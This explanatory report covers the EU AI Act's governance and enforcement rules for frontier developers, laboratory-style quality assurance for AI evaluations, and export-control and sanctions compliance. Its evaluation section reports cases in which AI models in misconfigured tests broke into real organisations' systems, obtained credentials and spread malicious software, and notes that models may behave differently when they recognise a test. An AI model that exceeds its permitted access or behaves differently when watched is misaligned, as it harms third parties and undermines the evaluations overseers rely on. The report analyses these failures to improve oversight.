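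The company divides these responsibilities among five levels: the board in its supervisory role (or another independent body), executive management, the operational teams, internal assurance providers (such as internal audit), and external assurance providers (such as outside auditors). The last two are included only "if available".

The arrangements in the table are optional. A company that adopts all of them, to the extent appropriate for its risks, counts as having allocated the responsibilities properly. If it prefers another structure, it may have to persuade the AI Office that the structure works. Small companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to a single board member.

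Samwald and colleagues give a chief risk officer and a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" as examples of who could do the support and monitoring. Whatever their title, the person must belong to executive management and must not be responsible for core business activities that may create systemic risk.

Some developers would have trouble meeting the second condition with their known arrangements. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was also its chief science officer when he was appointed, and OpenAI's safety teams come under its vice president of research and safety. Neither executive would fit the Code's description of a separate risk executive. Either company may have given that role to someone else or convinced the AI Office that its structure is good enough.

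Commitment 8 also leaves out some protections that bank supervisors consider important. It does not cover who appoints, pays or can dismiss the risk executive, and it gives this executive no veto. It does not mention a compliance function either, so a company could ask the same executive to judge the risks and to check that everyone follows the framework.

Its standard for assurance is stricter. The board must hear whether the company's processes are adequate, so a procedural review like Anthropic's annual one would not be enough by itself.

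The company's management must also monitor whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Evaluation teams need the same chips that researchers want for training. A team with too few chips may have to run shorter tests and could miss some of the model's capabilities.

Finally, signatories must promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of one include that staff can challenge decisions, that the company acts on internal reports, that its incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and that it doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. These signs are examples, not requirements. Perhaps the most useful example is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, because managers can't produce that result by writing a policy.

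### OpenAI's Irish subsidiary

OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", according to OpenAI. Another company in the group, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's law.

The Irish board's greatest power is probably over releases in the EU. Its directors could, at least in theory, refuse to release a model they thought too dangerous. They could also ask for more evidence before agreeing to a release, and they have good reason to, since their company is accountable to the Commission.

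The Irish subsidiary's directors have much less control over the model itself. Researchers elsewhere in the corporate group decide how to train it, how long to test it and how much computing power to use for safeguards. The Irish board can ask for changes, but the parent company would have to make them, and it can normally replace the subsidiary's directors. Keeping a model out of Europe also gives Europeans limited protection, because someone in another country could use it to attack a European hospital's computers.

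OpenAI says that the Irish board also sees material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework. It does not say who the Irish directors are, whether they see the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, or whether they must approve each release. A director who learns about a model only when the report is ready to send to EU regulators can do little except sign or object.

It is also unclear how OpenAI Ireland fits the arrangements in Commitment 8, under which the executives responsible for the risks should also run research or products. The Commission lists the signatory only as "OpenAI". If the signatory is the Irish company, the people who run its research probably work for another company. If it is the whole group, the Irish board is only one of several bodies that share the oversight.

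Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before they put a model on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Some use an outside firm such as Prighter, whose founder wrote about the first enforcement requests (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A representative may have less influence inside the company than a subsidiary's board, but has a clearer duty if the provider breaks the rules. According to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, a representative with reason to believe that the provider is breaking its obligations must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. Article 54 does not require a subsidiary's directors to resign and report the parent company, although the subsidiary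 is itself liable if it breaks the rules.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. OpenAI's maximum may depend on whether the Commission counts the turnover of the Irish company or of the whole group.

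The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published full summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

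A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine up to the same maximum. Compliance staff can coordinate the reply and meet the deadline, but they need technical staff to confirm that any answer about safeguards is true.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents. A month later, the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which added that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. By early December, the Commission did not seem to have fined any provider under these rules.

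Complaints and leaks may give the AI Office more information. According to Mätzler, it has opened one channel for complaints, one for whistleblowers and one for companies that build on other companies' models. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models. However, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain considered the office's projected staff and budget inadequate, and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

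The AI Office's work is also growing. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and the AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Following a ban like this is ordinary compliance work, because the company does not decide how many such images are acceptable.

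### Judging risk as a legal duty

The company decides which systemic risks are acceptable, but it has a legal duty to decide well. This could give its risk managers more influence. Most second-line officers can only advise, but under the Code, a company that finds a systemic risk unacceptable may not go ahead until it has dealt with the risk. A risk manager who can show that a risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria therefore has legal backing. She can also cite the Code when she asks for more staff or computing power.

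The duty to state when a justification would fail is especially useful because it lets compliance staff check whether the assumptions behind the risk managers' judgment still hold. For example, a company might release a model because its filters block requests about biological weapons, and write that this justification would fail if someone published a reliable way around the filters. If that happened, a compliance officer with no training in biology could see that the company must reassess the model.

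Companies would also find it difficult to satisfy the Code with paperwork that lacks substance if the AI Office reads it closely. Samwald and colleagues say that every measure should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The annual assessment has to cover whether a company's framework is adequate, so a company would have to fix an inadequate framework even if it had followed it perfectly.

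But the company both writes and applies the acceptance criteria. Managers who are determined to release a model can ask assessors to judge its risks acceptable instead of breaking the rule against unacceptable risks. OpenAI says that deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes "holistic judgment". That is sensible because the tests are imperfect, but it also makes a decision that suits the company hard to prove wrong.

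Legal duties may also make the reports less candid. If an analyst writes that she doubts a filter will work, the Commission could use that as evidence against her employer. The company's lawyers may soften the sentence, and next time she may raise the doubt only in conversation.

The documents also take up staff time that might otherwise go to looking for dangers nobody has listed. For each model, staff have to describe its design, tests, safeguards, security and expected use, and keep the descriptions up to date. Since the Commission concentrates on whether signatories adhere to the Code, a short-staffed AI Office may mainly check that the documents contain every section. A company could also satisfy Commitment 8 by appointing a risk executive whom everyone ignores, just as some American banks may have set up the risk committees that Congress required and then ignored them.

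Compliance officers and risk managers can disagree about how to handle harmful manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four of its listed risks, but OpenAI has not described any for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring a model after release will often work better than testing it beforehand. A compliance officer should report the missing tiers. A risk manager might reply that nobody yet knows how to measure this danger in advance, and that inventing tiers would be worse than admitting this. Invented tiers could improve OpenAI's compliance without making anybody safer. However, without the requirement, OpenAI would have less reason to develop a good measure.

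The argument that the Code produces paperwork is so far based on incentives and the experience of other industries, because the AI Office has only just started to examine what companies send it. The Office can test a company's reasoning by asking for many more samples of a model's answers, or by running its own evaluation and comparing the results with the company's report. Developers will probably take more care over their reasoning once the Office has tested one of them this way.

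## Could a laboratory-style quality assurance unit vouch for AI evaluations?

A quality assurance unit could confirm that a developer ran the evaluation it had planned and reported the results accurately, but not that the evaluation measured the right danger. The same limit has applied to these units in drug and chemical testing laboratories since the late 1970s, when American regulators began requiring them.

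### False and careless safety studies

Until the mid-1970s, regulators largely accepted safety studies of drugs, pesticides and industrial chemicals without question, according to *Development in the 1970s*, a training page from RQA, an association of research quality staff. Then mistakes and inconsistencies in some of the data led a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expert to visit Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago. The expert found incomplete data, fabricated records and animals living in unhealthy conditions, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*.

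Industrial Bio-Test was the largest private laboratory in the United States. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35 and 40 percent of all such tests in private laboratories, according to Rosner and Markowitz in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests. The fraud cast doubt on 15 percent of the pesticides approved for use in the country. In 1983, three men from the laboratory received prison sentences for doctoring data.

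Other laboratories had similar problems. FDA inspectors found that some companies had submitted studies too poorly conducted to show that a product was safe. The agency published its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules, 21 CFR Part 58, in December 1978. They took effect the following June and are still in the federal code.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its own principles of good laboratory practice (GLP) on 12 May 1981 (European Commission, 2002). Participating countries must accept each other's data if the laboratory followed these principles and the OECD's test guidelines, so a company can avoid repeating the same animal study for every regulator.

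Good laboratory practice (GLP) rules did not end fraud. ENSSER, a European network of scientists that criticizes industry testing, cites the case of Craven Labs in the 1990s, when GLP had been compulsory for years.

### What the unit does

The quality assurance unit's duties come from section 58.35 of FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978). Management can give them to any person or group except the study director, the scientist in charge of the study. For any study, the unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and conduct it. The rule seems to let a scientist who ran one study inspect another, which would help a small laboratory. The unit still works for the laboratory's management, so it is less independent than a bank's internal auditors.

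Before a study begins, the study director signs a protocol that sets out its purpose, design, methods and planned statistics. The quality assurance unit keeps a copy, along with a master schedule of every study at the laboratory that lists the start date, status, sponsor and study director. These records make it harder for a laboratory to run a study several times and report only the most convenient result.

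The unit inspects the study often enough while it is running to protect its integrity, and the inspector signs a record of any problems. The unit must immediately tell management and the study director about any problem that could affect the study's integrity, and it sends them regular written reports on everything else. It also checks that nobody departed from the protocol or the laboratory's standard procedures without authorization and a written record.

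Finally, the unit compares the report with the raw data and signs a statement that goes into the report. The statement gives the dates when the unit carried out its inspections and reported its findings. It does not have to state that the study was well designed or that the substance is safe.

The study director is responsible for the technical conduct of the study and for interpreting the results, approves any departure from standard procedures, and signs the final report. If the conclusion doesn't follow from the data, the study director is at fault, even if the quality assurance unit found every record in order.

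FDA officials can inspect and copy a laboratory's study records, but not the quality assurance unit's records of findings and problems. They can see when each inspection took place and who did it, and can ask management to certify that somebody followed it up. An inspector can therefore write frankly without giving the government a list of violations. But officials may find it harder to tell whether management ignored her findings.

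The agency can enforce the rules because companies need its approval. It will not consider a study in support of an application if the laboratory refuses an inspection. If milder measures are not enough, it can also disqualify a laboratory whose violations made its studies less valid. A company may still have to submit the rejected study, so it can't use the laboratory's sloppy work as an excuse to hide an unwelcome result.

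### The same duties in an AI evaluation

Most of the unit's duties have a fairly close equivalent in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

| Duty in a laboratory | Equivalent for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Keep a master schedule of studies | List every evaluation, including abandoned ones, with the model version, outside partners and responsible scientist |
| Keep copies of protocols | Store the tasks, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules as they stood before the first run |
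| Inspect studies in progress | Check that the test environment matches its description, and read transcripts while the runs continue |
| Check for unauthorized deviations | Check the log of changed prompts, dropped tasks and repeated runs for a reason and an approval |
| Compare the report with the raw data | Recalculate the published scores from preserved transcripts |
| Sign a statement for the report | Publish the dates of the inspections and of the reports to management |

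Laboratories must also establish the identity, strength, purity and composition of each batch of the substance they test. An AI developer would similarly record which version of the model it tested, which tools the model had, and which safeguards were on. In the invented release case, the January report would have stated that the model had no tools. The unit could have signed its statement truthfully, but the company would still have needed someone to notice in May that it was about to release something different from what it had tested.

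The employee survey that METR criticized shows what the unit might catch. Anthropic went back only to people who had given worrying answers, which the unit would have treated as a deviation unless the protocol allowed it. The unit could also have found the unanswered question by comparing the report with the responses. But it would have had no reason to object to the badly chosen answer options, because they were part of the survey's design.

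The FDA's rules do not cover basic exploratory studies, and AI developers could make a similar exception for testers looking for unexpected behaviour, who need to try things that nobody planned. Developers could apply the full procedure only to evaluations they use to justify a release.

Preserved transcripts need protection because transcripts from a biology evaluation may contain instructions that would help an attacker. Laboratories already restrict their archives to authorized staff. They generally keep the records for at least two years after a product's approval or five years after submitting the study, whichever is shorter.

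### The misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of the company's models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

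The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find information hidden on another computer in a fictional scenario. Anthropic told them that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment. Neither company noticed until late July, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

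In the most serious case, a model obtained login credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not detected the intrusions.

An inspector could probably have found the fault with a simple test before the first run, by trying to open an ordinary website from the test machine. Anthropic agrees that careful checks of internet access before the evaluations would have helped. But an inspector who checked only the documents would have found instructions stating that the model had no internet access, and might have approved the evaluation.

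Reading a sample of transcripts would have been much less reliable. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the intrusions in six of them. If an inspector had picked 1,000 of those runs at random, her chance of including at least one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04

or about 4 percent. She would have needed to read about 15,400 for an even chance. These figures may be too pessimistic, because other runs could have revealed the open connection even though no intrusion followed.

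However, searching all the transcripts was feasible. Anthropic found suspicious ones on the day it started looking and identified all three incidents by the next day. If it had searched the transcripts every week, it might have discovered the problem in April.

A trial run might also have exposed a fault. In two of the three incidents, the model looked for other targets after it had trouble reaching the fictional one. If the environment caused that trouble, staff could have found out by checking beforehand that the intended target was reachable.

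Some of the weaknesses were in the design, which is the study director's responsibility. One fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the instructions set no limits on where the model could look. An inspector who compared the instructions with the protocol would have found that they matched.

GLP also addresses misunderstandings like the one between the two companies. When several sites share a study, the OECD (1997) lets the study director delegate a phase of it but not responsibility for the whole study. Under such a rule, one named scientist would have had to take responsibility for the test environment even though another company provided it. Anthropic has since promised more rigorous checks on its vendors and more continuous monitoring of transcripts.

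### Changing methods and models that recognize tests

Toxicologists take years to agree on a new test, through a process that Tyl (2009) describes in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies*. One laboratory studies how the details of the method affect the results, then several others try it on known chemicals, some of them under code names. Experts review the results before regulators adopt the test. Seventeen laboratories took part in one such exercise.

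AI evaluators can't wait that long, since a new model can make even a two-month review like METR's out of date. There is also less agreement about what evaluators should aim for. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field has not settled on a definition of a "good evaluation".

A quality assurance unit can still be useful when evaluation methods change often. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) allows changes to a protocol as long as the study director records the reasons, signs them and dates them, and an AI developer could do this every month. But the unit's approval would mean less, because the unit would be checking compliance with a method that no other laboratory had tried. The scores would also be harder to compare from one month to the next.

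Unlike laboratory rats, models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. In Anthropic's incidents, the models instead mistook real systems for part of a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its malicious software would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A model that looks for such clues might also behave unusually well when it suspects it is being tested.

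An inspector can search the transcripts for reasoning about being tested and check that the report discloses it. But a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it. The unit could then truthfully confirm that the transcripts contained no such reasoning, and readers might wrongly conclude that the model had behaved as it would in ordinary use.

### The bisphenol A dispute

The main objection to relying on GLP is that a study can follow every rule and still be designed to answer the wrong question. This objection was central to a long dispute about bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. It can act like the hormone oestrogen, and scientists disagree about whether the small amounts in food are harmful.

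In 2008 the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority judged bisphenol A safe, relying mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). They gave much less weight to hundreds of academic and government studies, many of which had reported harm at low doses but had not followed GLP. Myers and colleagues objected that GLP ensures good records but doesn't ensure that the scientists chose a test sensitive enough to detect the harm.

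One of the GLP studies used a strain of rat that responded to a synthetic oestrogen only at more than 100 times the dose in contraceptive pills. Two others included a positive control, a substance with a known effect, to check whether the experiment could detect that effect. The positive control had no effect in either study, which normally means the experiment has failed.

The FDA's good laboratory practice (GLP) rules require staff to have suitable education, training and experience, and the protocol must describe how the study controls bias. Myers and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they claim that GLP specifies nothing about the technicians' skills or the quality of the design. But the rules do let the laboratory's own management decide whether the methods are adequate.

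Rochelle Tyl, who had directed some of the criticized studies, replied that regulators rely on such studies for their design as well as their records. She had given mice bisphenol A in their food, which is how people normally consume it, at six doses and with 28 mice of each sex in every group. An academic study that had found enlarged prostates used six or seven males per group, and larger studies had failed to reproduce its result. She also denied that her mice were insensitive to oestrogen, since she had seen some effects at a tenth of the dose she used in her positive control.

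The critics then challenged the records. In *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, vom Saal and Myers (2010) noted that Tyl had given three different ages at which her staff examined the same male mice: 14 weeks in the original paper, 18 in her reply and 24 at an FDA hearing. The mice's prostates were also much heavier than those in an earlier study at the same institute. The critics thought this suggested that the staff had dissected them badly or that the mice were diseased or contaminated.

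Tyl replied in *Good Laboratory Practices* (2010) that the original ages were approximate and that tissue samples showed neither unusual disease nor poor dissection. She added that FDA auditors had spent 11 days inspecting the records of her rat and mouse studies and had no findings. The audit is good evidence that she had not invented data, but it has little bearing on whether her studies could have detected the effects that the academic scientists reported.

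Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Industry had paid for Tyl's research on bisphenol A, and Frederick vom Saal's laboratory had produced the disputed finding about prostates. But they agreed more than the tone of their letters suggests. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues accepted in *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009) that record-keeping rules make fraud less likely, and objected only that they are not enough. Becker, Janus and colleagues, who worked for industry associations, agreed in *Good Laboratory Practices* (2010) that regulators should weigh both GLP and non-GLP studies. Their best argument for GLP was that it gives regulators the raw data to reach their own conclusions, which academic journals seldom did.

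American agencies later tried to combine the two approaches. An FDA laboratory ran a study with standard measurements, then sent tissue to 14 academic laboratories without telling them which animals had received bisphenol A. Regulators still disagree about how much exposure is safe. The European authority has set a safe daily intake of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, while regulators in North America, Australia and Asia see no significant risk from current exposure of up to about 500 nanograms, according to *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* argues that the joint study supports the stricter limit.

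### Wrong questions in AI evaluations

AI evaluators can also carefully measure the wrong thing. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 questions from AI benchmarks with the capabilities that matter under the EU's rules on systemic risk. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or do AI research. A quality assurance unit could confirm that a developer had run all these benchmarks correctly, but the results still wouldn't measure those abilities. Developers also run their own tests, some of which cover AI research, so the gap in their overall testing is smaller than the gap in these benchmarks.

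Positive controls would help with one version of the problem. Before concluding from a low score that a model lacks an ability, a developer could have a skilled person try the tasks in the same environment. If the person can't solve them either, the test may be broken. If the developer made this check part of every protocol, the quality assurance unit could confirm that someone had done it.

Developers could also follow the design of the joint bisphenol A study. A developer would run its evaluation under the supervision of a quality assurance unit, then give outside researchers the transcripts without the scores. The researchers could apply their own methods and look for dangers that the original test did not cover. For a disputed evaluation, this would add a judgment about whether the test was adequate, which the unit can't provide.

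### Proposals since 2025

Few published proposals since 2025 seem to apply laboratory-style quality assurance to dangerous-capability evaluations, though some cover parts of it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for how developers should report benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, because many published reports give too little detail about how the developer ran them. The standard resembles the FDA's rules on what a final report must contain. It does not address the quality of the evaluations, and a developer could follow it without anyone independent checking the report against the raw results.

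*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) focuses on outside reviewers and takes its report template from business accounting. Reviewers would interview the people involved with an AI system, map who is responsible for each stage, and compare the system with best practice. Interviews would not have helped much with Anthropic's test environment, because both companies believed it was offline.

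Regulators would also have less power to enforce such rules than the FDA has. A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a drug, so a rejected study can keep the drug off the market. American AI developers generally need no such approval to release a model. The EU's AI Office could come closer to the FDA's power by asking for more samples or running its own tests when nobody independent of the evaluation team has inspected the team's work. Developers might accept inspections more readily if California, New York and the EU agreed to recognize the results, as chemical regulators do under the OECD system.

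A regulator that favoured inspected evaluations would have to avoid the mistake that Myers and colleagues accused the FDA of making. A university team that finds a dangerous ability in a model may have no quality assurance unit and no master schedule, but its finding would still deserve a serious reply, especially if the developer had never tested for it.

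## How do export control and sanctions programs work at AI developers?

American AI developers must follow two sets of laws about foreign customers and staff. The Commerce Department's export controls restrict the supply of particular goods, software and technical knowledge. The Treasury's sanctions restrict dealings with particular people, companies and countries. A company can break either without knowing it, so its staff rely mainly on firm rules and records. They still need judgment when the paperwork does not show who will use a product, or when a lawful sale could do harm.

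### What the two bodies of law cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export regulations. Whether a company needs a licence can depend on the item, the destination, the recipient or the intended use. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organizations that generally need a licence to receive controlled American items.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs US sanctions. Americans may not do business with anyone on its list of blocked parties, even to sell something harmless. Embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea also ban nearly all trade with them. China is under no such embargo, so a developer dealing with a Chinese company has to find out who the company is and what it wants to buy.

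| | Export controls | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Licence needed for China and other arms-embargoed countries, and for companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is based there | No sale to a blocked party or an embargoed country |
| Remote computing | Licence needed above a set amount of computing power, since November 2026 | The same ban, which can cover services |
| Model weights | No specific control, but general limits on military and weapons uses | The same ban, with a possible exemption for "informational materials" |
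| Technical knowledge shared with foreign staff | Counts as an export to the employee's country if the technology is controlled | No direct equivalent |
| Access to a hosted model | Disputed | The same ban, which can cover services |

Lawyers call the sharing of controlled technology with foreign staff a "deemed export". If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen without American permanent residency, the law treats this as sending the designs to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the colleague must actually receive the technology. Under a 2016 BIS rule, a brief glimpse of an item or the possibility of access is not necessarily enough, but giving a foreign employee a model's weights probably is.

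### What followed the AI diffusion rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and a control on the weights of advanced models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It kept the older chip controls, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). It also warned that supplying computing power to train models for Chinese companies was a red flag, a sign of a possible violation that the supplier must investigate.

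BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026, in the same document that introduced controls on remote computing. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them in another country. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

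The new rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in another restricted country, access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts for

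1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and the limit works out at about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that file reports.

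The remote-access rule may apply to AI developers that never sell chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers computing power used to train or supply models for companies from restricted countries. A developer that rents a foreign data centre should therefore expect questions about its own customers. But the rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought the bill was necessary.

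### Two 50 percent rules

The Treasury treats a company as blocked if blocked parties own 50 percent or more of it, even if the company is not on any list itself. In September 2025 BIS adopted a similar affiliates rule for foreign companies owned by parties on the Entity List and certain other lists.

National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains how to count ownership stakes. Separate stakes are added together, so two listed companies that own 30 and 20 percent of a customer bring it under the rule. A company covered in this way also passes the restriction on to companies it owns. If a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of a customer, the customer is covered because the holding company is itself covered and owns more than half of the customer. This is true even though multiplying the two stakes gives only 36 percent.

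BIS suspended the affiliates rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. It has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 without changing the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The Treasury's rule remains in force.

### The steps of a program

A 2019 Treasury framework divides a sanctions program into management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and training. The Commerce Department's guidelines for exporters are similar and add procedures for obtaining licences and correcting violations.

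Management commitment means that executives give compliance staff enough money, authority and independence to refuse business. The company then assesses where it could encounter restricted parties. For an AI developer, likely points of contact include direct customers, resellers, cloud platforms that offer its models, foreign data centres and its own foreign staff.

Internal controls turn this assessment into procedures. The company might check every business customer's name against the government lists, block connections from unsupported countries, and put an account on hold when a check raises a question. The procedures also need to name the person who can release the hold. Someone independent of the team then tests whether the controls work, for instance by trying to open an account under a slightly misspelled name from the Entity List. The Treasury recommends training at least once a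 year for the staff who need it. At an AI developer, that would include the sales team, recruiters, and engineers who share technical files.

The risk assessment requires the most judgment. If it omits resellers, staff can follow every later step correctly and still supply a blocked company.

### Liability without fault

The government can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know it was breaking the law. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) notes that under the affiliates rule, lack of knowledge may reduce the penalty but is not a complete defence. The Treasury takes the same approach to sanctions. Criminal penalties require a willful violation.

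This gives companies a strong reason to refuse doubtful customers. Suppose a developer expects to earn $10,000 from a customer and sees a 5 percent chance that a blocked company owns half of it. The maximum civil penalty under either body of law is roughly $375,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. At the maximum, the expected penalty for one violation would be

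0.05 × $375,000 = $18,750

which is more than the customer is worth. Actual penalties are usually much lower, especially when a company reports its own mistake. But the company also saves the cost of a long investigation if it has a simple rule for refusing such customers.

Records are valuable because both departments consider the quality of a company's program when they set a penalty. An employee who says she checked a customer carefully will be more convincing with a dated copy of the ownership register. Companies must keep records for ten years under the sanctions rules and five under the export rules.

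Some export controls, including the one on remote computing, depend on what the supplier knows. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

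### A customer in Singapore

A hypothetical developer sells access to its models in Singapore but not in China, and refuses companies that are more than 50 percent Chinese-owned. A software company in Singapore applies for an account. A Shanghai company owns 60 percent of the applicant through a holding company in Hong Kong.

The developer's screening software checks the names of the customer and its directors against the government lists and finds no match. Singapore is also a permitted country, so a developer that checked nothing else would open the account.

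A compliance analyst next checks who owns the customer. The Singapore register shows the Hong Kong company's stake, and the Hong Kong register shows that the Shanghai company wholly owns the Hong Kong company. She screens both names, saves the documents and puts the application on hold. The developer's procedures don't let her approve a customer with a majority owner in China, so she sends the file to the head of trade compliance. The sales manager can add facts to the file but has no say in the decision, which depends on who the parent is and what the customer wants.

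| Situation | What American law required in early December 2026 | What company policy adds |
|---|---|---|
| The Shanghai parent is on no list | Probably nothing for ordinary access to a hosted model | Refusal |
| The parent is on the Treasury's list of blocked parties | Refusal, and freezing any money received | Nothing |
| The parent is on the Entity List | No automatic restriction on the customer while the affiliates rule is suspended | Refusal |
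| The parent is on no list, but the customer wants the use of 1,000 H100 chips in a Japanese data centre | A licence for the chip supplier or the data centre | Refusal |

The developer refuses the customer in every row, but the head of trade compliance should record whether the reason is law or company policy. The developer's executives can make an exception to company policy, perhaps after asking a risk manager how dangerous the customer is, but not to the Treasury's rule.

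The analyst might also learn that a listed company owns part of the customer but be unable to find out how much. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that the affiliates rule requires an exporter in this position to determine the share or apply for a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) claims that this duty applies even during the suspension. That is debatable, since BIS introduced the duty with the rule it has suspended, but a cautious developer would put the customer's application on hold anyway.

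### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

The hypothetical developer's policy is close to Anthropic's. Anthropic already refused service in China and certain other regions, but Chinese companies continued to use its models through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore barred organizations controlled from these regions through ownership, including any that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could all be affected.

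Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rule. Governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help their intelligence services. Chinese companies could also use Claude for distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. Anthropic turned these judgments about risk into a rule that compliance staff can apply. It did not explain in the announcement how it finds out who owns a customer. It also has a commercial interest in the rule, since it mentioned the danger of these companies competing with American ones.

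OpenAI does not offer its products in China either, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes. It began blocking software connections from unsupported countries in July 2024. It also bans accounts based on what their users do. In October 2025 it described banning accounts that seemed linked to Chinese government bodies and had asked for help with plans to monitor social media. Such a ban can catch a user whose ownership papers look harmless, but only after the user has had access for a while.

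### The order against Anthropic

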